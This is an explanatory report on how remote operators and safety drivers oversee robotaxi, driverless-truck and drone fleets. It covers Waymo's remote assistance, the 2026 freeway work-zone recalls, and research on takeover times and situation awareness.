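# Human oversight of autonomous vehicles and drone fleets: intervening in real-time critical situations

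## Why driverless cars and drones still need people

People who oversee autonomous vehicles watch, advise, move or stop cars, trucks and drones that otherwise operate by themselves. Some sit inside the vehicle. Others sit in operations centres, sometimes on another continent, and know the vehicle only through its cameras and a data link. They are few compared with the vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 remote staff on duty at any one time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

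### One request, from the car to the operator and back

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains how the company's remote staff work through the example of a car approaching a construction site where the crew has set out the cones in an unusual pattern. The pattern may mean that a lane shifts or closes, and the car's software cannot tell which. The software sends a question to an operations centre about which lane the cones close. An agent opens the live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, beside a 3D picture of what the software has detected around the car, and can rewind the feeds to see what happened earlier before answering. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to follow.

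Driverless trucks work in much the same way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an "unusual road closure" as an example of when one of Aurora's trucks calls for advice. Interiano was replying to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several companies about their remote staff. In Waymo's reply, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, writes that advice reaches the car on average "a matter of seconds" after the request, including transmission both ways and the time the agent needs to look and respond. The software keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the problem itself before the agent answers. It also checks any advice against its sensor data. In one case that Waymo published on video, the software delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it, and moved once the road was clear. After answering, the agent returns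 to a common pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. A *remote operator* is any person away from the vehicle who monitors, advises or controls it, and a *request* is the call for help that the vehicle sends. An ADS's *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its makers designed it. The odd cone layout can lie well inside that domain, so a car can be unable to work out how to go on even when it can handle the road and the weather.

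If no human answers, the vehicle must respond on its own, and this response is called its *fallback*. It seeks a stable, stopped state, called a *minimal risk condition*, to reduce the risk of a crash. An Aurora truck might pull off the freeway, and Interiano writes that a missing answer should not affect the truck's safety. McNamara likewise says that Waymo's requests for human help are not meant for real-time collision avoidance. By the companies' own account, the remote operator is mainly there to keep a trip going, while the ADS is meant to prevent crashes. In practice these roles are less distinct, because a stopped vehicle can be a hazard to traffic behind it.

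### Levels of automation and remote roles

SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 an ADS performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and a person must be ready to take over when it prompts them. At Level 4 the ADS performs its own fallback as well, within its operational design domain, so nobody has to sit at the wheel. Robotaxis and driverless trucks are Level 4 vehicles. (Level 5 would be the same thing without limits on where and when.)

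A Level 4 vehicle may still carry a *safety driver*, a person inside whose job is to watch the ADS and take over. Waymo went back to using safety drivers on freeways in November 2026, after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The company suspended freeway rides everywhere and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

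*A Survey on Remote Operation of Road Vehicles* (Amador, Aramrattana and Vinel, 2022) distinguishes three roles for people outside the vehicle. *Remote driving* means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle in real time from a distance. *Remote assistance* means giving information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself, as in the case of the cones. *Remote monitoring* means watching vehicles from a distance to notice problems. SAE defines remote driving and remote assistance but not remote monitoring. The survey adds monitoring because a person who only observes has no direct influence on the vehicle until they switch to one of the other roles.

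Assisting a driverless car can be hard to distinguish from driving it. In one of SAE's examples of assistance, a car stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote operator sees that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The operator doesn't steer or brake, but as Amador and colleagues note, SAE counts detecting and responding to objects as part of the driving task, so the operator has done some of the driving. Companies differ in how much of the driving they let their staff do.

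A drone's *remote pilot* is the person on the ground who is responsible for the flight, even when software controls the aircraft. In flight *beyond visual line of sight* (BVLOS), the pilot cannot see the aircraft directly and relies on data it sends back. *Lost link* is the loss of the command connection between pilot and aircraft.

### What automation leaves over

The need for people does not fall in step with the software's progress, partly because automation removes the easy work first. Motional, another robotaxi developer, gives figures for this in its own letter to Markey. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting past unusual static obstacles. By March 2026, after the company had improved lane changing and other avoidance manoeuvres, the share was about 6%. These shares show that the operators' job had changed almost completely within four years, but not whether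 the operators were any less busy. The situations that Motional says can still involve its staff include odd traffic controls at pickup points and emergency scenes, where the right course depends on what other people are doing.

Taxi drivers do more than drive. They talk to the police at a crash, push or steer a stalled car out of the way, and calm passengers who are frightened or unwell. Without a driver, other people have to do these jobs. At Waymo, a senior group called the Event Response Team responds to collisions, deals with police and riders, and arranges towing. When a car cannot continue, Waymo sends roadside staff, who unlock it from outside, get into the driver's seat and drive the passenger to the destination.

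Drivers do some work so ordinary that it is easy to overlook, such as remembering a traffic officer's last signal and staying put when they briefly lose sight of the officer, as they usually do. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a recall that followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then its view of the officer was temporarily blocked. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) treats a shooting in Austin as evidence of the limits of remote supervision when the public needs urgent intervention. An officer who needs to move an empty car can't shout to a driver through the window and first has to reach someone remotely.

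### Rare events in a large fleet

A larger fleet gives the operations centre more events to handle, even if each vehicle is no worse than before. If *N* vehicles are on the road and each meets a certain kind of event *r* times an hour on average, the centre has to deal with *N* × *r* events an hour. For example, an event that comes once in 1,000 hours of driving happens about once every 100 days to a car that is on the road ten hours a day. With 3,000 cars on the road, it happens three times an hour on average. Similarly, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once a century on average, but it would come up about four times a week over the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026.

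Waymo's fleet grew by about half in nine months, from 3,000 cars in February to 4,488 in November. It had reached at least 3,871 by June, when the US vehicle safety regulator acknowledged a recall covering that many of the company's fifth-generation systems (NHTSA, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a recall in November covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. If each car spent as many hours on the road as before, the rate of events per vehicle would have had to fall by a third over those nine months to keep the total number level.

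*r* also does not stay fixed as *N* grows. A company expands by entering new places, which have their own road layouts, weather and local habits. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo spread to 15 US cities, its vehicles kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

A fleet's safety record can improve while the work of looking after the fleet increases. In Los Angeles County, Waymo reported 69 crashes in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still. The crash rate per mile fell as the count rose, according to Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). Nationally,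 Waymo's own figures show 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, as reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The rate matters most to passengers and pedestrians, but the staff's workload depends on the count, because even after a minor scrape someone has to document the scene, speak to the other driver and decide whether the car can go on.

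### Bainbridge's ironies

People will deal with what the software cannot, but it is unclear how well they will do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined the same question in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to mechanise, often with little support for doing them.

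Automation leaves people with two kinds of tasks: monitoring for problems and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the plant swings around the target. After months of only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the plant like an inexperienced one. Takeovers also usually happen because the situation is abnormal and the automation can't handle it, so Bainbridge concludes that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

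A person called in by an alarm also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Without that preparation, a person who must act at once has very little information to go on.

Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A person also cannot check some of the computer's decisions in real time, because engineers installed it to make those decisions better and faster than a person can.

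She recommends that the system shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Some processes can't be shut down immediately, such as an aircraft in the air, which has to be stabilised first. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Handling slower failures depends on people who practise. She therefore describes it as perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, because they so rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the argument three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persist.

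This applies almost exactly to the safety driver, who watches a system that nearly always works and may have to take the wheel at speed. It applies less well to remote assistance, because agents who answer requests from a whole fleet get steady practice at the common ones, and Bainbridge grants that frequent alarms keep operators experienced. But these agents get little practice at rare requests. If an event occurs once in 100,000 vehicle-hours, a fleet with 3,000 cars on the road will encounter it about every 33 hours. If those events are spread evenly among the 70 agents on duty, each agent handles one about every 2,300 working hours, which is more than a year of full-time shifts. Waymo has a tool for one such rare situation, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a high-speed lane onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, no one had used it outside training.

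### The case that the need is shrinking

The opposing view is that these problems come from immature technology. Software learns from the cases that people resolve for it, so each kind of request should become rarer until hardly any are left. Motional says it can use human-reviewed paths as training data for this purpose, and static obstacles have nearly disappeared from its requests, which suggests that the method works. Waymo said in 2024 that its system needed less help as it improved. In a 2026 letter, McNamara wrote that improvements had "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile and that requests do not grow in proportion to mileage. McNamara added that the company expects the improvement to continue and will adjust its staffing to match.

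The claim is plausible, and it is relevant because only a falling *r* can offset a growing *N*. But Waymo gave no figures and told Markey that the frequency of requests was a trade secret, so no outsider can compare the fall in the rate with the growth of the fleet. Waymo also argues in the letter that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the ADS performs, since the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That is fair, but it makes a fall in the number an equally poor measure. The rate of requests also excludes police calls, stalled cars and collisions, which staff would have to handle even if the software never sent another request about cones.

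A larger difficulty is that the software requests help only when it has detected a problem. California imposed its freeway ban after three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, and the state had recorded similar incidents in May, as Kelety reported. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed that July, gives two possible causes for the defect: the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone at all. Software that has not recognised a construction zone has no reason to request help, so a count of requests per mile does not distinguish that drive from one on an open road.

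## Which situations call for a human, and how long each leaves

Designers of remote oversight have to decide which events a remote operator can do something about. In most cases they can decide by asking how soon someone will get hurt, whether the vehicle detects that it has a problem, and what happens if nobody acts.

### Time, recognition and the cost of waiting

The *time budget* of an event is the time between its first sign and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. It can be too short for any person to respond. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a 9-year-old crossing mid-block near a school in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports. At a hard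 braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, slowing that much takes about 0.7 seconds. Even a remote operator watching that car could hardly have braked sooner than the software did.

To recognise an event, the vehicle's software must determine that it cannot safely continue as planned, which takes more than detecting an object. A car does this when it stops and requests help because it cannot tell which lane the cones close. If it instead mistakes the closed lane for an open one, its software has missed the problem, and its time budget can run out before anyone in the operations centre knows that something is wrong.

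The risk of waiting depends largely on where the vehicle is. A car that stops in a side street because it can't interpret the scene may annoy other drivers for ten minutes without hurting anyone. If it stops in a freeway lane, a driver 200 metres behind it travelling at 65 mph will reach it in about seven seconds unless they brake or swerve. A drone that hovers while it waits for an answer uses up its battery.

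The table applies the three questions to the main types of event. Its times are rough estimates calculated from typical speeds, distances and reserves, and the time in a particular case can be much shorter or longer.

| Event | Typical time until harm | Does the vehicle recognise it? | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imminent collision | Under 1 to 3 seconds | Usually, though sometimes too late | The software brakes or swerves, or the vehicle crashes |
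| Sensor or computer failure | Under 1 second if steering or braking fails at speed; minutes if a backup works | Usually, through self-checks; less reliably if a sensor degrades slowly | The backup stops the vehicle, possibly in a bad place |
| Ambiguous scene | Seconds when moving; minutes or more when stopped | Often | The vehicle waits and blocks traffic, or picks the wrong path |
| Instructions from police or road workers | Seconds to a minute | Unreliably | The vehicle disobeys and may enter a space that people believe is closed |
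| Blocked or stranded vehicle | Seconds in a fast lane; hours in a quiet street | Usually | Traffic backs up, or another vehicle hits it |
| Passenger emergency | A few minutes in a cardiac arrest; longer for most illness | Rarely, unless the passenger calls | The trip continues while the passenger gets worse |
| Aftermath of a crash | Seconds to minutes | The impact, usually; injuries or a fire, less often | A second collision, or delayed help for the injured |
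| Hostile interference | Seconds for a physical attack; up to days for a hidden intrusion | A blocked path, yes; false data, often not | Passengers stay trapped, or the vehicle acts on false data |
| Drone: lost link | Seconds to many minutes, depending on nearby traffic and battery | Yes, when the signal times out | The drone follows its programmed response |
| Drone: satellite-navigation jamming | Seconds near obstacles; minutes in open air | Usually; a convincing false signal may pass unnoticed | The drone drifts off its route |
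| Drone: conflict with a crewed aircraft | About 10 to 30 seconds | Only with suitable sensors or traffic data | The crewed aircraft has to avoid it, or they collide |
| Drone: low battery | Minutes | Yes | The drone lands wherever it can, or falls |
| Drone: sudden weather | Seconds for a gust; minutes for a storm front | It can measure wind at its position, but often not what lies ahead | The drone loses control or uses up its reserve |

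The time left in a conflict with a crewed aircraft depends on the closing speed and the distance at which the drone detects the aircraft. A drone flying at 20 metres per second head-on towards a light aircraft flying at 50 closes the gap at 70 metres per second. If the drone's sensors detect the aircraft at 1.5 kilometres, the two would meet in about 21 seconds, and a turn would have to begin before then to avoid a collision.

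When a collision is only a second or two away, the software has to handle it. Remote operators are best suited to recognised events in which the vehicle can wait safely, such as an ambiguous scene on a quiet street. Other events leave perhaps ten seconds to a few minutes, and whether a remote operator can act in time depends on how quickly the alert and video arrive and the operator decides.

### How researchers compile such lists

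Nobody can write a complete list of events, and the people who have tried started from different places. For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 safety experts who know one site well: the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, a private site where a project is introducing a Level 4 shuttle bus. The experts came from traffic safety, bus driving, event management and marshalling, and had three to nine years of experience. In two sessions of about an hour, they wrote situations that might trouble the shuttle on sticky notes and placed them on a map of its route. One note read "Stag on road", because a stag sometimes jumps the fence and runs across a 15 mph road.

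The interviews produced 105 scenarios. Medojevic and colleagues argue that crash records would have missed many of them, because staff who know about a hazard work around it and prevent the crashes that would have been recorded. Most of the scenarios involve animals, objects or other road users, but the experts also described problems caused by what the researchers call local control. For example, the centre's staff sometimes send traffic through the car parks to make room for a longer queue, and all transport on the site can be suspended when a member of the royal family arrives at the neighbouring airport. The site's control room has no direct line to the shuttle, so the vehicle or its remote operator has to work out the new rules from temporary signs and people in the road.

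The researchers then judged whether each scenario would challenge the vehicle's perception, its manoeuvring or its decisions. Only 18 of the 105 scenarios involved a single kind of challenge. The most common combination was perception and manoeuvring, as when a roll of carpet lies across the road, which accounted for 42 scenarios. Another 28 involved all three. Adding up the categories, perception plays a part in 92 of the 105. This matters because a vehicle that misperceives a scene may fail to detect that it needs help.

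These are counts of the kinds of event that experts thought of, so they don't show how often each occurs, and no vehicle had failed at any of them in a test. The catalogue describes the actors, the road and the challenge but not the time until harm. A designer would have to add that time to distinguish the stag, which leaves about a second, from the carpet, which can wait. Medojevic and colleagues caution that a scenario the software can't handle may also be too hard for the remote operator.

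*Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons for needing a human even once the technology matures: system failures, situations outside the operational design domain, and passengers who need support. The researchers worked for TRL, a British transport research company, on Project Endeavour, which aimed to speed up automated vehicle services in the UK. Each test vehicle at the time carried a safety driver and a test assistant, and the researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed people in the industry to find out what would have to replace them.

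Starting from jobs includes work that a list of road hazards omits, such as looking after passengers. It also sets a standard for comparison. The UK code of practice for trials allowed a remote operator to replace the safety driver only if the operator provided the same level of oversight, and Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found it unclear how a company could demonstrate that. They also doubt that anyone will ever list every rare case, so they treat unforeseen situations as a lasting reason for remote operation.

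The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) addresses remote intervention as part of the safety case, an operator's argument that its system is safe. In France, this argument relies on driving scenarios. The ministry says the safety case has to include remote intervention if the system needs it to operate safely. The document assesses whether each of eleven functions, from monitoring the surroundings to talking to police and passengers, meets the legal definition of remote intervention, which is giving the ADS instructions about a manoeuvre, a route or a stop. Talking to a police officer gives the ADS no instruction, but it also belongs in the safety case if it can affect safety.

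This non-binding method, which the ministry calls a first step, adds failures of the oversight itself to the list. The ministry cites European type-approval rules under which the scenarios should include faults in the remote equipment and the absence of the remote operator. The same rules bar the ADS from resuming normal operation after a crash until its self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe state. In one US crash reported to NHTSA, a freeway collision spun a Waymo car, which came to rest across two lanes and then pulled forward twice to try to leave the road. A check might be useful in such a case because moving a car that has just been hit is dangerous, although so is staying in live traffic.

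### Events the vehicle does not report

Under the European rules, an ADS must also report major faults to the remote operator "upon detection", which cannot cover faults the system fails to detect.

A vehicle's software can detect a hazard and still choose the wrong response, as two Waymo recalls show. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because, on faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA reopened the school bus question in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times.

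Software can also lose track of something it had correctly recognised. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's filing, a car stopped at a traffic officer's signal on 8 May 2026 but then lost sight of the officer behind cross-traffic. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. From the operations centre, a car making this mistake looks much like any car setting off from a junction.

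The operations centre can start work on an event as soon as the vehicle reports it, but if the vehicle does not, work starts only when somebody else notices, perhaps a passenger, a police officer or an employee checking the car's route against a list of closures. At 60 mph a car drives through a mile-long closure in one minute, and it reaches a crew 100 metres beyond the first cones in under four seconds. A remote operator who can answer within seconds cannot help if the first report arrives after the car has left the closure.

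Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so if one robotaxi misreads a road closure, others from its fleet behind it may do the same. An alarm that comes too late to help the first car can still have some value, because the company can steer the rest away.

### Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026

The first freeway work-zone entries that led to a Waymo recall this year happened in Phoenix. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, according to the recall report Waymo wrote for NHTSA. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have known about them without relying on the cars' cameras. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under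 construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a passenger's account of one of the May incidents. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were heading home to San Francisco when their car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade remembers construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The car later left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. The couple understood the situation while it was happening, so passengers are a possible source of warning, although they are likely to be frightened and some trips carry no passengers.

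Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The new software improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. By 29 June, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the update. According to the recall report, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

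The fix failed on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo met a *traffic break* on Interstate 280, which the California Highway Patrol was running so that a crew could clear debris. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. According to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, video shows the car edging towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitating before officers close the gap and the car moves back into line. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder.

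The two November incidents may be different kinds of failure. A car that drives through a closure at speed may not have detected it. The car on Interstate 280 plainly detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get round them, but it seems to have treated them as slow or stationary traffic rather than as an order to stay back. Hogan comments that driving is social behaviour as well as a set of rules, and that a human driver who had never seen a traffic break would still follow the police car's lead.

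California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless freeway operations on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incidents had happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. Kelety reported that Waymo began a wider suspension of freeway rides the same day. The company filed a new recall on 19 November, which, according to Rivers, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

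Waymo says that none of these eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. Hogan does not expect that the car on Interstate 280 would have done much damage, because Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things. That is reasonable, since collision avoidance keeps working in a closed lane. But road workers step into a closed lane because they expect no traffic there, and eleven incidents are too few to show that cars can enter one without endangering them. If one such incident in ten led to a collision, and the incidents were independent, there would still be nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing no collisions in eleven incidents.

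As of 30 November 2026, Waymo had no software fix for the closed-lane defect, and its interim remedy was to keep driverless cars off freeways. To end the ban, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV would review that evidence before deciding whether to lift the ban.

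### Were remote staff consulted?

The public record does not show whether remote staff played any part in the spring incidents. Waymo did not state in its June recall report to NHTSA, or in the 2 July update, whether any of the thirteen cars sent a request or whether anyone in an operations centre saw what they were doing. Waymo, the DMV and the Highway Patrol have not addressed these questions in their public statements about November either. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the traffic break. This rules out one way in which remote staff might have learned of it, but not the others.

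The answer would change what needs fixing. If the cars did not ask for help, the fault lies in detection, and more or better-trained remote operators would have made little difference. If a car did ask and got bad or late advice, the fault lies at least partly in the oversight. The June recall report gives two possible causes, both in the cars' software, but a report on a software defect would not need to mention the staff.

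The updated report says that Waymo made operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. It does not explain what the staff can now do or what alerts them, and the new capability depends on that alert. One possible trigger is the software change that slows the car when it *might* be in a construction zone, because it does not require certainty. If the threshold for slowing is low, cars will slow down on open freeways for cones left on the shoulder and staff may face a stream of false alarms, but if it is high, some cars will again drive through a closure without alerting anyone.

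## Working out whether a remote human can act in time

A remote operator can prevent harm only if every step between the first sign of trouble and the vehicle's response fits into the time budget. Designers can check this by adding up the steps:

*recognition + wait for an operator + transmission + understanding + decision + transmission back + vehicle response < time budget*

Recognition is the time the vehicle's software takes to detect that it needs help and send a request. The wait lasts until an operator is free and opens the request, so it depends on how many other requests are pending. The vehicle's video and data then travel to the operator, who has to understand the scene and decide what to do, and the answer travels back. Vehicle response is the delay between the answer's arrival and a change in the vehicle's motion. The car also needs distance to brake or change lanes, which reduces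 the time available for all these steps.

For cars, one-way transmission usually takes between a tenth and a third of a second, while understanding an unfamiliar scene can take from a few seconds to minutes. Recognition may take a fraction of a second or may never happen, in which case speeding up the later steps cannot help.

Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" runs from the request to the arrival of the advice, so it leaves out recognition and vehicle response. An average is also a poor basis for this test because it hides the slow cases. If each of the seven steps stays within its allowance 95% of the time, independently of the others, at least one step will run over in about 30% of cases. The whole chain will be late less often than that, because a quick step can make up for a slow one. To find out how often it is late, a company has to time whole cases and look at the slowest.

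### Taking over from inside the car

Most experiments on how fast people step in concern Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away but have to take over on request. The measured takeover times are a rough lower limit for remote driving, because the driver is already in the car and the request doesn't have to travel over a data link or wait in a queue.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, including a meta-analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues (2019). Mean takeover times in that meta-analysis averaged 2.72 seconds, but ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another. Favarò and colleagues (2019) studied 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose means lay between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues interpret the contrast as a difference between real cars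 and simulators. Attention may also explain part of it, since people who test a prototype on the road are probably watching it, while many experimenters deliberately distract their participants.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeovers without an emergency. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and received takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds (Claims Journal, 2017). They took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control and were slower when distracted.

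The slowest takeover times matter more to a designer than the average. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed, with most people responding near the average and a minority taking far longer. A company that set its time budget at the average would leave many drivers too little time.

Heavy traffic also slows people's responses. Körber and colleagues (2016) alerted drivers with a sound and varied the number of cars around them. Young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either case. Drivers probably spent most of the extra time in heavy traffic working out where the other cars were, which a remote operator also has to do.

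A driver can grab the wheel before they know what to do with it. Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure it up to the first conscious input, which researchers generally define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues cite findings that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. Measuring only until the hands are on the wheel therefore misses the extra seconds drivers need in a difficult situation.

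A driver's input can be conscious and still be poor. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with five seconds acted sooner but drove worse. More time helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer, rather than give everyone the same amount of time.

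A remote agent can respond quickly without understanding the scene. If the car proposes a path, the agent can approve it a second after opening the request and miss a cyclist beside the car. A company that measured only speed would rate that response as good. Waymo says it measures its agents' correctness as well as their handling time.

### What a screen leaves out

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley described these as three levels, each depending on the one below. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies her model to remote operators. An operator has to see a pedestrian, understand that she is crossing the car's lane, and predict what will happen next. Because sensors, a network and a screen come between the operator and the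 road, the operator can misperceive the scene, and then the understanding and the prediction will be wrong as well.

A remote operator does not feel a slope, a skid or hard braking through the seat, as a driver in the car does. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) therefore recommends that researchers testing remote drivers ask them specifically about the road's slope and the car's speed.

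Sound can warn remote staff of something the cameras don't show, such as a siren behind a building. Zoox's letter to Markey describes a tool that lets its staff see and hear what the car does. Motional gives its agents access to the exterior cameras and sensors, but no cabin audio.

Depth is harder to judge on a flat screen. When people in a car move their heads, near objects shift against distant ones, but the picture from a fixed camera lacks this cue. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* cites a 2001 study in which people who watched a remote scene on video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

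Lack of context may be a remote agent's biggest disadvantage compared with a driver in the car. By the time a driver reaches an odd junction, they have been on the street for some minutes and know how heavy the traffic is, whether the road is wet and what the van in front has been doing. An agent answering a request from a pool of cars knows none of this. Bainbridge's process operators avoided the same problem by coming in before their shifts, but remote agents can't prepare this way for requests that arrive without notice.

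Waymo's agents can recover some of this context by rewinding the camera feeds, but that takes time, so it suits a stationary car.

Several participants in the interface study *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) said the live video was so dominant that an operator might miss a warning sign at the edge of the screen. The study recommends keeping such elements to a minimum and, where appropriate, placing them on top of the video, where the operator is already looking.

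### How long understanding takes

Estimates of how long people need to understand a traffic scene vary widely, partly because researchers ask people to understand different things. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a review published by the UK government, gives response times of 3 to 20 seconds for a person inside an automated car. People perceive the basics quickly but take longer to make complex judgements.

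An experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) comes closer to a remote operator's position, because the participants watched traffic on video. They then reproduced the layout of the cars on a three-lane road. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own. A remote agent needs to know those speeds to merge a car into moving traffic, but not to say which lane the cones close.

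Operators can understand a situation much faster when the vehicle reports what went wrong. In field trials of semi-autonomous off-road vehicles, Scholtz and colleagues (2004) found that operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned course had failed, and 162 seconds when it requested help without giving a cause. Today's cameras and displays are much better, so an agent in a robotaxi centre probably needs less time in both cases. The more than fivefold difference is still a good reason to have the software send a specific question, such as Waymo's question about which lane is closed.

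The operator may also have been doing something else. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds in a study using a Level 4 vehicle. A company can ban phones and books from the operations floor, but operators' attention can still drift during a quiet shift.

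Research specifically on remote drivers is still new. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten people eight videos from four types of road. When each video stopped, they asked the participants to describe what was happening and what could happen next. Free descriptions show what people notice without a prompt, but the study cannot establish how long an operator needs, because it had only ten participants and they never had to act. In *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger, Wilbrink and colleagues (2026) address that question directly for remote drivers who receive a takeover request from a Level 4 vehicle.

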